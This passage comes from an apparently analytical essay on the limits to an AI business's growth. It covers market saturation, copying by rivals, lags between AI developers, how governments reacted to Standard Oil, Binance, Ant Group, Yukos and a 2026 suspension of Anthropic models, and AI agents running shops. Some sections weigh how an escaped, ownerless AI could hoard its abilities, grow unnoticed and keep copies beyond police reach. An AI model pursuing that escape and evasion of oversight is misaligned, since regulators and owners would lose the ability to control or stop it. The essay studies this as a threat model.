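At the same ratio of computing to revenue, an AI would need about $730 billion of computing a year by the time its revenue reached 1% of world output, or $1.26 trillion. That is more than 18 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and someone would have to build most of that capacity. Even an AI that earned $100 for every dollar of computing would need $12.6 billion a year, about a third of what Anthropic now spends. Trading might need less hardware than almost any other business of that size, but price impact would limit its profits long before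 a shortage of computers did.

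## Customers run out and rivals copy

A business with all the managers, money and computers it needs still has to find buyers. The more it sells, the fewer people are left who want the product and don't have it. Its success also attracts rivals, who copy what it does.

### How a market fills up

The simplest description of a market filling up is the logistic curve. Let s be the share of all possible customers who already use a product, and suppose that users win over other people at a rate r. Some of the people they talk to are users already, so the share grows at

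ds/dt = r × s × (1 − s)

A product's percentage growth rate is r × (1 − s), where s is its share of the market and r is its growth rate when that share is close to zero. The rate is still 99% of r when the product has 1% of the market and 90% when it has 10%, but only 50% when it has 50%. The table follows a product that starts with 0.1% of its market and at first doubles its users every year.

| Year | Share of the market | Share if it had kept doubling | Growth over the past year |
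|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 97% |
| 7 | 11% | 13% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% | 80% |
| 9 | 34% | 51% | 66% |
| 10 | 51% | 102% | 49% |
| 12 | 80% | 410% | 20% |

For about seven years the curve is hard to tell apart from pure doubling, so it is hard to estimate the size of the market from early sales. A firm with 3% of a small market and a firm with 0.3% of a large one grow at almost the same pace. A market with ten times as many customers delays the slowdown by only 3.3 doublings, or 18 months at Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026.

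The logistic curve doesn't explain where the first users come from. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who buy without copying anyone. In Bass's model, the number of new buyers per year, as a share of the market, is

(p + q × s) × (1 − s)

where p measures how readily people buy on their own and q how strongly existing users influence them. Past applications of the model have found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. Differentiating the formula shows that yearly sales grow at a rate of q − p − 2qs. With the average values, that is 35% a year at launch, 27% when a tenth of the market has bought, 16% at a quarter and zero at 46%. Sales then fall, because Bass was describing goods such as televisions, which people buy once and keep for years. A subscription business keeps charging its existing customers, so its revenue levels off instead.

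The video-calling company Zoom went through most of this curve in about two years. It had 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million the following April, nearly five doublings in four months. In the quarter that ended in January 2021, its revenue was 369% higher than a year before. Growth was 21% a year later and 4% the year after that. The pandemic had compressed years of adoption into a few months without making the market much larger, so by then nearly everyone who needed video calls had a way to make them. Microsoft was also including a rival product, Teams, in office software that many firms already paid for.

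Zoom still had revenue of about $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023. It also tried to expand into call-centre software by offering about $14.7 billion in shares for Five9, but Five9's shareholders rejected the deal.

### How soon rivals copy

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms about how quickly their secrets got out. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

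Rivals who know how a product works still have to learn how to make it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, described a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, copying a product took 65% of the money and 70% of the time spent on the original. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the inventor had practical experience that no patent described. Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

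Copying also became faster over the twentieth century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long the first seller of each of 46 major new products had the market to itself. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attributed the drop largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms.

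Copying shrinks an advantage by lowering prices. Suppose every firm in an industry makes a part for $100, and one finds a way to make it for $20. It can charge $99 and keep $79, while the customer gains $1. Once a second firm learns the method, the two undercut each other and the price falls towards $20. The method still saves $80 on every part, but customers now get nearly all of that saving. Competition between AI companies may already have this effect, since price cuts and discounts held back Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

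Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of an innovation's value innovators keep across American business outside farming. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), they captured about 7% of that value in the first year, and their share then shrank by 20% a year. Overall, they kept about 2.2%.

An innovation that is permanently worth $1 million a year to society shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. The innovator earns $70,000 in the first year, $56,000 in the second and $44,800 in the third. At an interest rate of 9% a year (chosen for illustration), the innovator's total earnings are worth about $263,000 today, and society's gains are worth about $12.1 million.

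The average covers very different industries. A drug company with a strong patent keeps far more than 2.2% of the value it creates, while a discovery in weather forecasting earns its discoverer almost nothing. Investors have often expected too much. Nordhaus calculated that the $6 trillion rise in the value of American technology firms between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if the firms kept 90% of the value they created. At the historical rate, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

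A bigger advantage may be harder to keep. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield reported, based on only about 20 cases, that the gap between society's return and the innovator's was wider for more important innovations and for those that were cheap to copy. An AI that kept 2.2% of the value it created would have to create about $57 trillion a year, or 45% of world output, to earn profits equal to 1% of world output.

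### How far behind the other AI developers are

Researchers measure the lead of the best AI models in months. They usually compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The lead is how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' skills in cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI had previously estimated a gap of six to ten months.

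| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on the AISI's analysis | August 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
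| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

The shorter estimates may understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models* used 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

The companies that sell closed models are even closer to one another. On Epoch AI's scale of general ability, Google's best model in February 2026 scored 156.6. In April, Anthropic's best release scored 156.2 and OpenAI's scored about 159. Epoch equates eight points with four months of progress, so less than two months separate the highest and lowest of these scores, and their margins of error overlap.

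All of these lags are shorter than the year that Mansfield's firms typically had. How much a lead is worth depends on how fast everyone is growing. If both parties double every D months, a party that is L months ahead is larger by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of 5.4 months, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as large as its follower, and an eight-month lead makes it 2.8 times as large. If growth sped up to one doubling a month and the leads stayed the same, the leader would be 16 times as large with a four-month lead and 256 times as large with an eight-month lead.

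### Hanson's case against a runaway leader

Hanson thinks such leads rarely keep growing unchecked. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he pointed out that Marx and Engels expected each industry to fall to a monopolist and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Most scholars no longer expect this, even without regulation, though many people still find it plausible. A firm gains from doing work itself when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise it is usually cheaper to buy from a specialist, so growing larger stops being profitable. De Grauwe and Camerman found that the largest companies grew slowly between 1980 and 2000, which fits this view.

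Hanson also argues that innovation is seldom "lumpy". Progress usually consists of many small improvements by many different people, and no single improvement puts its owner far ahead. If each improvement raised productivity by 10%, a team would need 97 in a row to reach the 10,000-fold rise that Christiano thought necessary to outcompete everyone else. The team would have to make nearly all of them itself and keep rivals from copying the early ones while it worked on the later ones.

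Hanson was responding to a report by Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, often from different firms. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that one system trained to do a whole job usually beats one assembled from parts, as had happened in language and vision. Shah has mostly been right so far, since a single model now writes software, translates and proves theorems. But several companies have built such models at nearly the same time, as we would expect from Hanson's argument about innovation.

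The best reply to Hanson is that AI may be an unusual product because it can also do research. Unlike a better furnace, a better AI can help design its own successor. The firm that has it first can use it for months before its rivals have anything as good, and might make many of the 97 improvements before the first one leaks. Its lead would then grow with each generation. The firm could make copying even harder if it stopped selling its best models and used them only internally.

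A commenter on Forethought's essay added that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If one country progressed at 100 times the normal rate, ideas would not leak out 100 times as fast. A rival four months behind would be missing 33 years' worth of ordinary progress. This assumes that the rival also copies at human speed. A rival whose research AI is only slightly worse can use it to study the leader's products and reproduce the results.

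### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's essay applies this argument to countries. It assumes that AI can eventually do both mental and physical work, so output can pay for more labour and growth keeps accelerating. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one starts with an economy 50% larger. At 3% growth, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead once output is doubling every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

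Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy. A country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world on its own, since the countries producing the other 75% could trade with each other and grow faster. It would first need more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in America's output relative to everyone else's would take the United States from 25% to over 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

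Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Other countries can train their models on the answers of any AI that is for sale, and they can take apart any chip or robot they buy. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, with its graph of how results improved with more computing, made similar models easier to build. To stop copying, a government would have to ban many sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

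A company could coordinate such an effort more easily, but it would have less time. Forethought's hypothetical company, whose capital doubles every month, needs a nine-month lead over its rivals in AI to outgrow the world. Most measured lags between AI developers are shorter than that.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled a leading economy and a following one. In the simplest version, the leader has better technology (a gap of x) and uses it more widely (a gap of z), with both gaps measured in logarithms. After the initial head start has faded, they change at the rates

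dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = −bz + ρx

Here a is the speed at which copying closes the technology gap, and b is the speed at which the follower catches up in use. β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how much the leader's use grows because its technology is better. If a and b are positive, the gaps keep growing only when βρ is greater than ab. Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the follower still catches up. If both are 0.3, the gaps eventually grow by 10% a year.

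The full model adds limits on computers and capital. A shortage of computers slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the richer economy can afford more of them. An accompanying essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that matching a rival's models is different from matching its economy.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of three months to two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In half of the runs, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

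These proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The technology gap could shrink by up to 30% a year or widen on its own by up to 50%, with every value in between equally likely. About 62% of the runs should therefore have a gap that widens on its own, as it would if AI improved itself. Such runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. This implies that roughly 78% of the runs with self-improving technology reached that gap, compared with only 5% of the others.

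Sytsma derived the 50% figure partly by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive copying. If only a twentieth survived, the upper limit would be about 10% a year. The model assumes how much leaks out, so its results can't be used to estimate it. The model also assumes that AI can replace any worker and that nobody loses control of it. Its results do suggest that followers should act early. In one test, the follower tried to slow the leader's research and limit its access to computers once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength effort prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improvement but in only 6% of those with it.

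### Selling or hoarding

Any AI with an edge, or its owner, has to choose between selling the ability and keeping it for private use. Selling brings in money quickly, attracts investors and shows how the product performs in real work. It also lets rivals study the product. Hoarding protects the edge for longer but gives up most of the revenue. If wealth doubles every D months while the edge lasts, and the edge lasts T months, the edge is worth

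T/D doublings

In an invented example, a seller doubles its wealth every four months, but rivals catch up after eight months, so it doubles only twice. A hoarder that doubles its wealth only once a year but keeps its advantage for three years doubles three times. The hoarder ends up richer, although the seller is ahead for the first two years.

Renaissance Technologies kept its methods secret for decades by trading on them instead of selling them, but its earnings were limited because large trades move prices against the trader. An AI could avoid that limit by using its abilities to produce ordinary goods and selling only the goods, since a buyer of cheap steel learns little about how the seller made it. Mansfield's survey suggests that this protection is limited, because the details of new processes also generally leaked within about a year. But many industrial secrets leave with employees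 who change jobs, and an AI's copies wouldn't move to a competitor unless someone stole them.

Theft is a serious risk for AI models because a thief gets the whole product at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current security can't stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, so a leader may not be able to build a large lead. The thief would still need enough computers to run the model and enough skill to improve it. A hoarder can sell an older model and keep the newest one for its own use, which brings in some money while revealing less.

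A backed AI's owner may have to keep selling. Anthropic, for example, has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and could hardly pay them if it stopped. If an unbacked AI escaped from a company, that company would still have the same model and probably a better one in development. If recent lags continue, anyone could download an equally good model within about four to eight months. Even if the AI doubled its money every 2.3 months, as fast as Anthropic's revenue grew in its best quarter, it would turn $1 million into only about $11 million in eight months. To keep its edge after that, it would have to improve itself faster than whole companies improve their models.

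### From one market to the next

A firm that has filled its market can keep growing by entering another, as Amazon did when it went from books to other goods and then to renting out computers. But entering markets at a steady pace doesn't keep growth exponential. A firm that fills one equal-sized market each year doubles in its second year, grows by 50% in its third and by only 11% in its tenth. To keep doubling each year, it has to enter one new market, then two, then four, then eight.

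Few human firms could keep doubling by entering new markets, because each market needs people who understand it. A general AI already knows something about nearly every trade, and its owner can set copies to work in many of them at once. It could keep doubling this way for longer than any company has, though not indefinitely. The US government classifies businesses into just over 1,000 industries, so an AI that started in one and kept doubling the number it worked in would be in nearly all of them after ten doublings.

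An AI that can work in many markets takes longer to run out of customers, but a rival that copies it does more damage. A conglomerate with a hundred businesses has a hundred sets of secrets, and a rival that learns one set threatens only one business. An AI's advantage in every market comes from the same weights, so a rival that matches the model can challenge it in all of them at once.

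## Laws and governments respond

Even if a business has enough managers, money and customers, a government can still fine it, break it up or jail its owner. Governments have taken anywhere from days to decades to act against a private power that everyone could see.

### Standard Oil and Binance

By 1879, nine years after Rockefeller founded it, Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining. Public hearings in New York that year exposed the secret discounts it received from railways. The Supreme Court ordered its breakup 32 years later, in May 1911, but litigation took only the last four and a half of those years. The United States had no federal law against monopolies until Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the federal government waited another 16 years before using it to sue Standard Oil.

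Competitors had already reduced Standard's share of refining to about 65% by 1911, as new firms grew up around the oilfields of Texas and elsewhere. The breakup made Rockefeller richer, because shareholders received stakes in 34 separate companies and the prices of those shares soon rose.

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched in 2017 and became the world's largest within about a year. American officials began investigating it in 2018, and they already had the laws they needed. Because Binance served American customers, it had to register with the US Treasury and guard against money laundering, but it did neither. However, *4-year-old Binance investigation stalls because 3 different DOJ offices can’t agree* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) described a dispute inside the Justice Department over whether to charge the company's executives or collect more evidence first.

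Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. That was about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion profit it had made from American users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. It was also only about 11 weeks of revenue at the 2021 rate of $20 billion a year (Fortune, 2022).

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". He resigned as chief executive and spent four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*). The pardon followed extensive lobbying, and Binance had by then boosted the Trump family's crypto interests by billions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder* (2025). Zhao still owns an estimated 90% of the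 exchange. Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $96 billion before the plea, and *Forbes* put it at $110 billion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Zhao disputes the *Forbes* figure, but on either estimate he kept nearly everything that Binance gained by growing before it complied with the law.

### Ant Group and Yukos

Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company that Jack Ma controlled, ran the world's largest money-market fund by 2017. In late 2020 it was about to sell almost $40 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The sale would have valued the company at about $310 billion, more than any of China's four big state-owned banks (McGregor 2020, *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*).

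On 24 October Ma told a conference in Shanghai that regulators worried too much about financial risk and held up innovation. On 2 November regulators published a draft of stricter lending rules. The next day they halted Ant's share sale, less than 48 hours before trading would have begun, according to The Economist's *Regulators spoil Ant’s party less than 48 hours before it starts trading*. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites a change in the regulation of financial technology, after which Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing.

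It took days to halt the sale but more than two years to settle Ant's future. In January 2023 the company announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from over 50% to 6.2%, according to DW's *China* (2023), though shareholders' financial interests did not change. That July regulators ended their investigations with a fine of $984 million (Fortune, 2023). Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at $78.5 billion, according to Chen (2023), about a quarter of what it had expected in 2020.

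Mikhail Khodorkovsky lost far more. His bank won control of the Russian state oil company Yukos in a much-criticised auction in 1995, and by 2003 he was the richest man in Russia and Yukos pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. He gave money to opposition parties, and at a televised meeting in February 2003 he confronted President Vladimir Putin about official corruption. Armed agents arrested him on his plane that October.

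Prosecutors accused Khodorkovsky of fraud and tax evasion, and the tax authorities demanded about $28 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the government auctioned Yukos's main production unit, which soon passed to the state oil company Rosneft. Yukos ceased to exist in 2007. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison and kept only a small part of his fortune that he held abroad. An international tribunal awarded Yukos's main shareholders $50 billion in 2014, but Russia has refused to pay.

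### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government moved even faster against Anthropic in June 2026, although it punished nobody. In April, the company had announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary government previews of new models and ruled out compulsory licensing. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its latest Mythos model, with stronger safety filters.

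At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was checking Fable about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

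The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act's rules let officials send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to obtain a licence before exporting something. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

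The law may not have covered this use, but Anthropic obeyed within hours. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also described the export rules as a strained fit and looked for other powers the government might have used.

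The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks also wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern.

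On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable was back by 1 July, 19 days after the letter. In return, Anthropic promised to let the government test its most advanced models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The company kept its models, owners and plan to go public. Its older models stayed available throughout, and its revenue still rose by 144% that quarter.

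The directive came three days after Fable's release, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes. The government could act so quickly because it had already decided that the technology mattered. The order of 2 June described AI as a strategic asset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. They didn't need months to learn what the product was or which department should deal with it.

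The same concern also made the government want the models available again. Federal agencies were among the users of Mythos, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry. A state that considers a technology strategic may therefore restrict a company within hours and lift the restrictions within weeks, especially if foreign rivals are only a few months behind.

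OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. At the government's request, it first gave access only to a small group of partners, and it received approval for a broad launch around 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, such requests are voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models in October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. If officials review each model before its release, they can respond before the public knows it exists.

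### What makes governments slow or quick

The table counts each delay from when officials could hardly have missed the company's power, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | When its power was visible | When the government acted | Delay | Legal tool | What the owner kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1879, public hearings | May 1911, breakup | 32 years | Antitrust law | Shares in all 34 successors |
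| Yukos | 1996, when Khodorkovsky was among Russia's leading tycoons | October 2003, arrest | 7 years | Fraud and tax law | A small part of his fortune |
| Binance | 2018, largest crypto exchange | November 2023, guilty plea | Over 5 years | Money-laundering and sanctions law | About 90% of the company |
| Ant Group | 2017, largest money-market fund | November 2020, listing halted | About 3 years | Stock-exchange rules | His financial interest, but few votes |
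| Anthropic | April 2026, Mythos announced | 12 June 2026, models withdrawn | 2 months | Export controls | Everything, after 19 days |

One plausible explanation is that governments act sooner when they can easily see a growing power, already have a law that fits, and face a target with few allies in office. A business should become harder to overlook as it grows. The cases only partly support this explanation.

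Fast growth seems to attract attention sooner. Standard Oil became notorious after nine years, while Binance was under investigation within about a year of its launch. But officials often watched for years without acting. Ant and Yukos had long been famous when their owners publicly criticised the authorities, who then acted against Ant within ten days and against Yukos's owner, Khodorkovsky, within eight months. An AI company that grew just as fast but gave officials no cause for alarm might have much longer before they acted.

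How fast a government acts depends less on whether it has a suitable law than on whether that law lets officials act before proving their case. Prosecutors had a suitable law to use against Binance from the start and still took over five years, whereas the Commerce Department acted at once under a law that may not have applied. The government had to prove its case in court before it could break up Standard Oil, but export controls and listing rules let officials stop a company before it can contest the decision. Khodorkovsky was also arrested long before his trial, in Russia, where courts seldom refused the government.

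Allies seem to affect how a case ends more than when it begins. Zhao's allies came too late to prevent a guilty plea but helped him get a pardon. Enemies may make a government respond sooner. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking skills. Wealth did not protect Anthropic, which was already worth more than $900 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

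A government acted in all five cases, so they probably make governments look quicker than they are. Google dominated internet search by the mid-2000s, but the Justice Department did not sue it over this until 2020. The department won in 2024, and a year later the judge declined to break the company up. Parliament, which had full authority over the East India Company, took eight years to begin supervising its rule in Bengal.

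A delay that was tolerable with Standard Oil could be far too long with an AI, because the AI's business keeps doubling while the government prepares to act. At Anthropic's doubling time of 5.4 months in the third quarter of 2026, a business would grow about 29% during a two-month delay. It would grow about a thousandfold during a court case as long as Standard Oil's, which took 54 months, though a shortage of customers or computers would almost certainly slow it first. If the doubling time fell to one month, the business would quadruple even if the government responded within two months.

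### An AI with an owner

A backed AI works under its owner's licences. A new bank may need years to get permission to take deposits, but an AI that a licensed bank puts in charge of lending can start the same day. The AI can also make contracts. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can make a contract that binds the program's user, even if no person reviewed it.

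The owner is normally responsible for the AI's mistakes as well. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its chatbot had given about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An owner who expects to pay for an AI's mistakes has good reason to check its work, and checking slows the AI down.

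The owner also gives a government the easiest way to reach the AI. One letter to Anthropic made Fable 5 unavailable to hundreds of millions of people, because the company controlled every authorised copy and refusing would have put its foreign staff, federal customers and share sale at risk. Law therefore slows a backed AI less than a new human business at first, but can stop it more suddenly later. The same laws may offer little protection if the owner is the government or has powerful friends there, because the government may not want to stop the AI.

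### An AI without an owner

Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and go to court. No major country gives an AI this status. An unbacked AI can't open a bank account in its own name, and banks must identify the people behind a company that opens one. People or companies that held assets for the AI would be the legal owners.

Most court cases on whether an AI can be a legal person have been about inventions. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a program called DABUS could not be named as the inventor on a patent, because the law requires an inventor to be a person. Idaho and Utah have gone further, with laws against granting AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

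The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because manufacturers might use it to escape liability, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs own property and sue, which goes much further than the 2017 suggestion. By contrast, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should have legal duties without necessarily having any rights.

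Rights would make it much easier for an AI to build wealth, but they would also make that wealth easier to see and to take. An AI with its own bank account would have records that tax officials could inspect and money that a court could seize if it broke the law, so it would have more to lose from disobedience than an AI without legal standing. Which effect is larger depends on whether an AI with rights would use them openly, and nobody has experience of this.

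Courts can sometimes act against a software-run organisation that has never registered as a company. In 2023 an American court ordered Ooki DAO, a group whose digital token holders voted on how to run its trading program, to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The judge treated the group as a "person" that regulators could sue. But people held the tokens, so the ruling doesn't show that a court could act against an AI with no human members.

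An unbacked AI would also find it hard to recover anything the authorities seized. Chen Zhi's lawyers can dispute the American seizure of the bitcoins linked to Prince Group, but an AI can't file a claim, and a person who claimed the money for it would have to explain where it came from.

### Could it grow unseen?

A government can't respond to an unbacked AI it hasn't noticed, and the AI would have no reason to announce its abilities or sell shares to the public. It might also choose to grow slowly. A business with $1 million of revenue looks like millions of others, and officials seldom examine one closely unless someone complains.

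Staying unnoticed becomes much harder as the sums grow. A business with costs like Anthropic's and $1 billion of annual revenue would spend more than $500 million a year on computing. Few data centres have customers that large, and the data centres' owners and lenders would want to know who was paying. An AI that earned $100 for every dollar it spent on computing would need to spend only $10 million to earn the same revenue. That spending might attract little attention, but $1 billion a year would still pass through banks and markets, and tax officials, trading partners and competitors would all have reasons to ask about it.

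Large thefts attract attention at once. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the $1.5 billion Bybit theft five days after it happened. Yet the authorities recovered little of the money, because a government protected the thieves.

Secrecy is therefore more likely to postpone a response than to prevent one. Suppose an AI business goes unnoticed until it has $1 billion and then doubles every 5.4 months. If governments stop it within two months, it reaches about $1.3 billion. If they take 70 months, nearly as long as Binance operated before its guilty plea, it would in theory reach about $8 trillion, or 6% of world output. Other limits would bind long before that, but the size it reaches still depends heavily on how quickly governments act once they notice it.

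Stopping an unbacked AI could take much longer than stopping Fable, because officials would have no company to write to. They would have to find the computers it used and the people who held its money, perhaps in several countries. Many of those people might cooperate quickly, since they would face prosecution and owe the AI nothing. But copies in a country that refused to help could keep running, much as Conti's members worked from Russia, beyond the reach of American police.

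## What AI agents have earned when running a business

The limits on growth matter only if an AI can make a profit. Since 2025 several organisations have tested this by giving AI agents a shop, a café, or just some money and a computer. Nearly all the agents with real customers lost money, although the best models have become much better at running a simulated business.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

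In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payments. For about a month the agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

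Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that lost money under an AI agent called Claudius. Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at bargaining. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

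Anthropic thought better tools and newer models would fix most of these mistakes, and the results of the second phase largely supported this. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. By December 2025 it rarely had a loss-making week and also ran machines in New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Its revenue was still tiny, and at one point it had taken in only $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

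Anthropic also had a second agent act as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that the business made money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

Claudius had the unusual advantage of not having to find customers, since they worked in the same building and were curious about it. But many of them also enjoyed tricking it, and outsiders were harsher. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a similar machine with a starting balance of $1,000, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, Futurism reported.

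### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench*, because a real shop can't be run twice under the same conditions. Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that the best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule. In the current version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year without human help. Suppliers may cheat or fail to deliver, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

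The early 2026 scores in the table come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the September scores come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last row is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, as given in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Model | Scores from | Final balance |
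|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Early 2026 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | Early 2026 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
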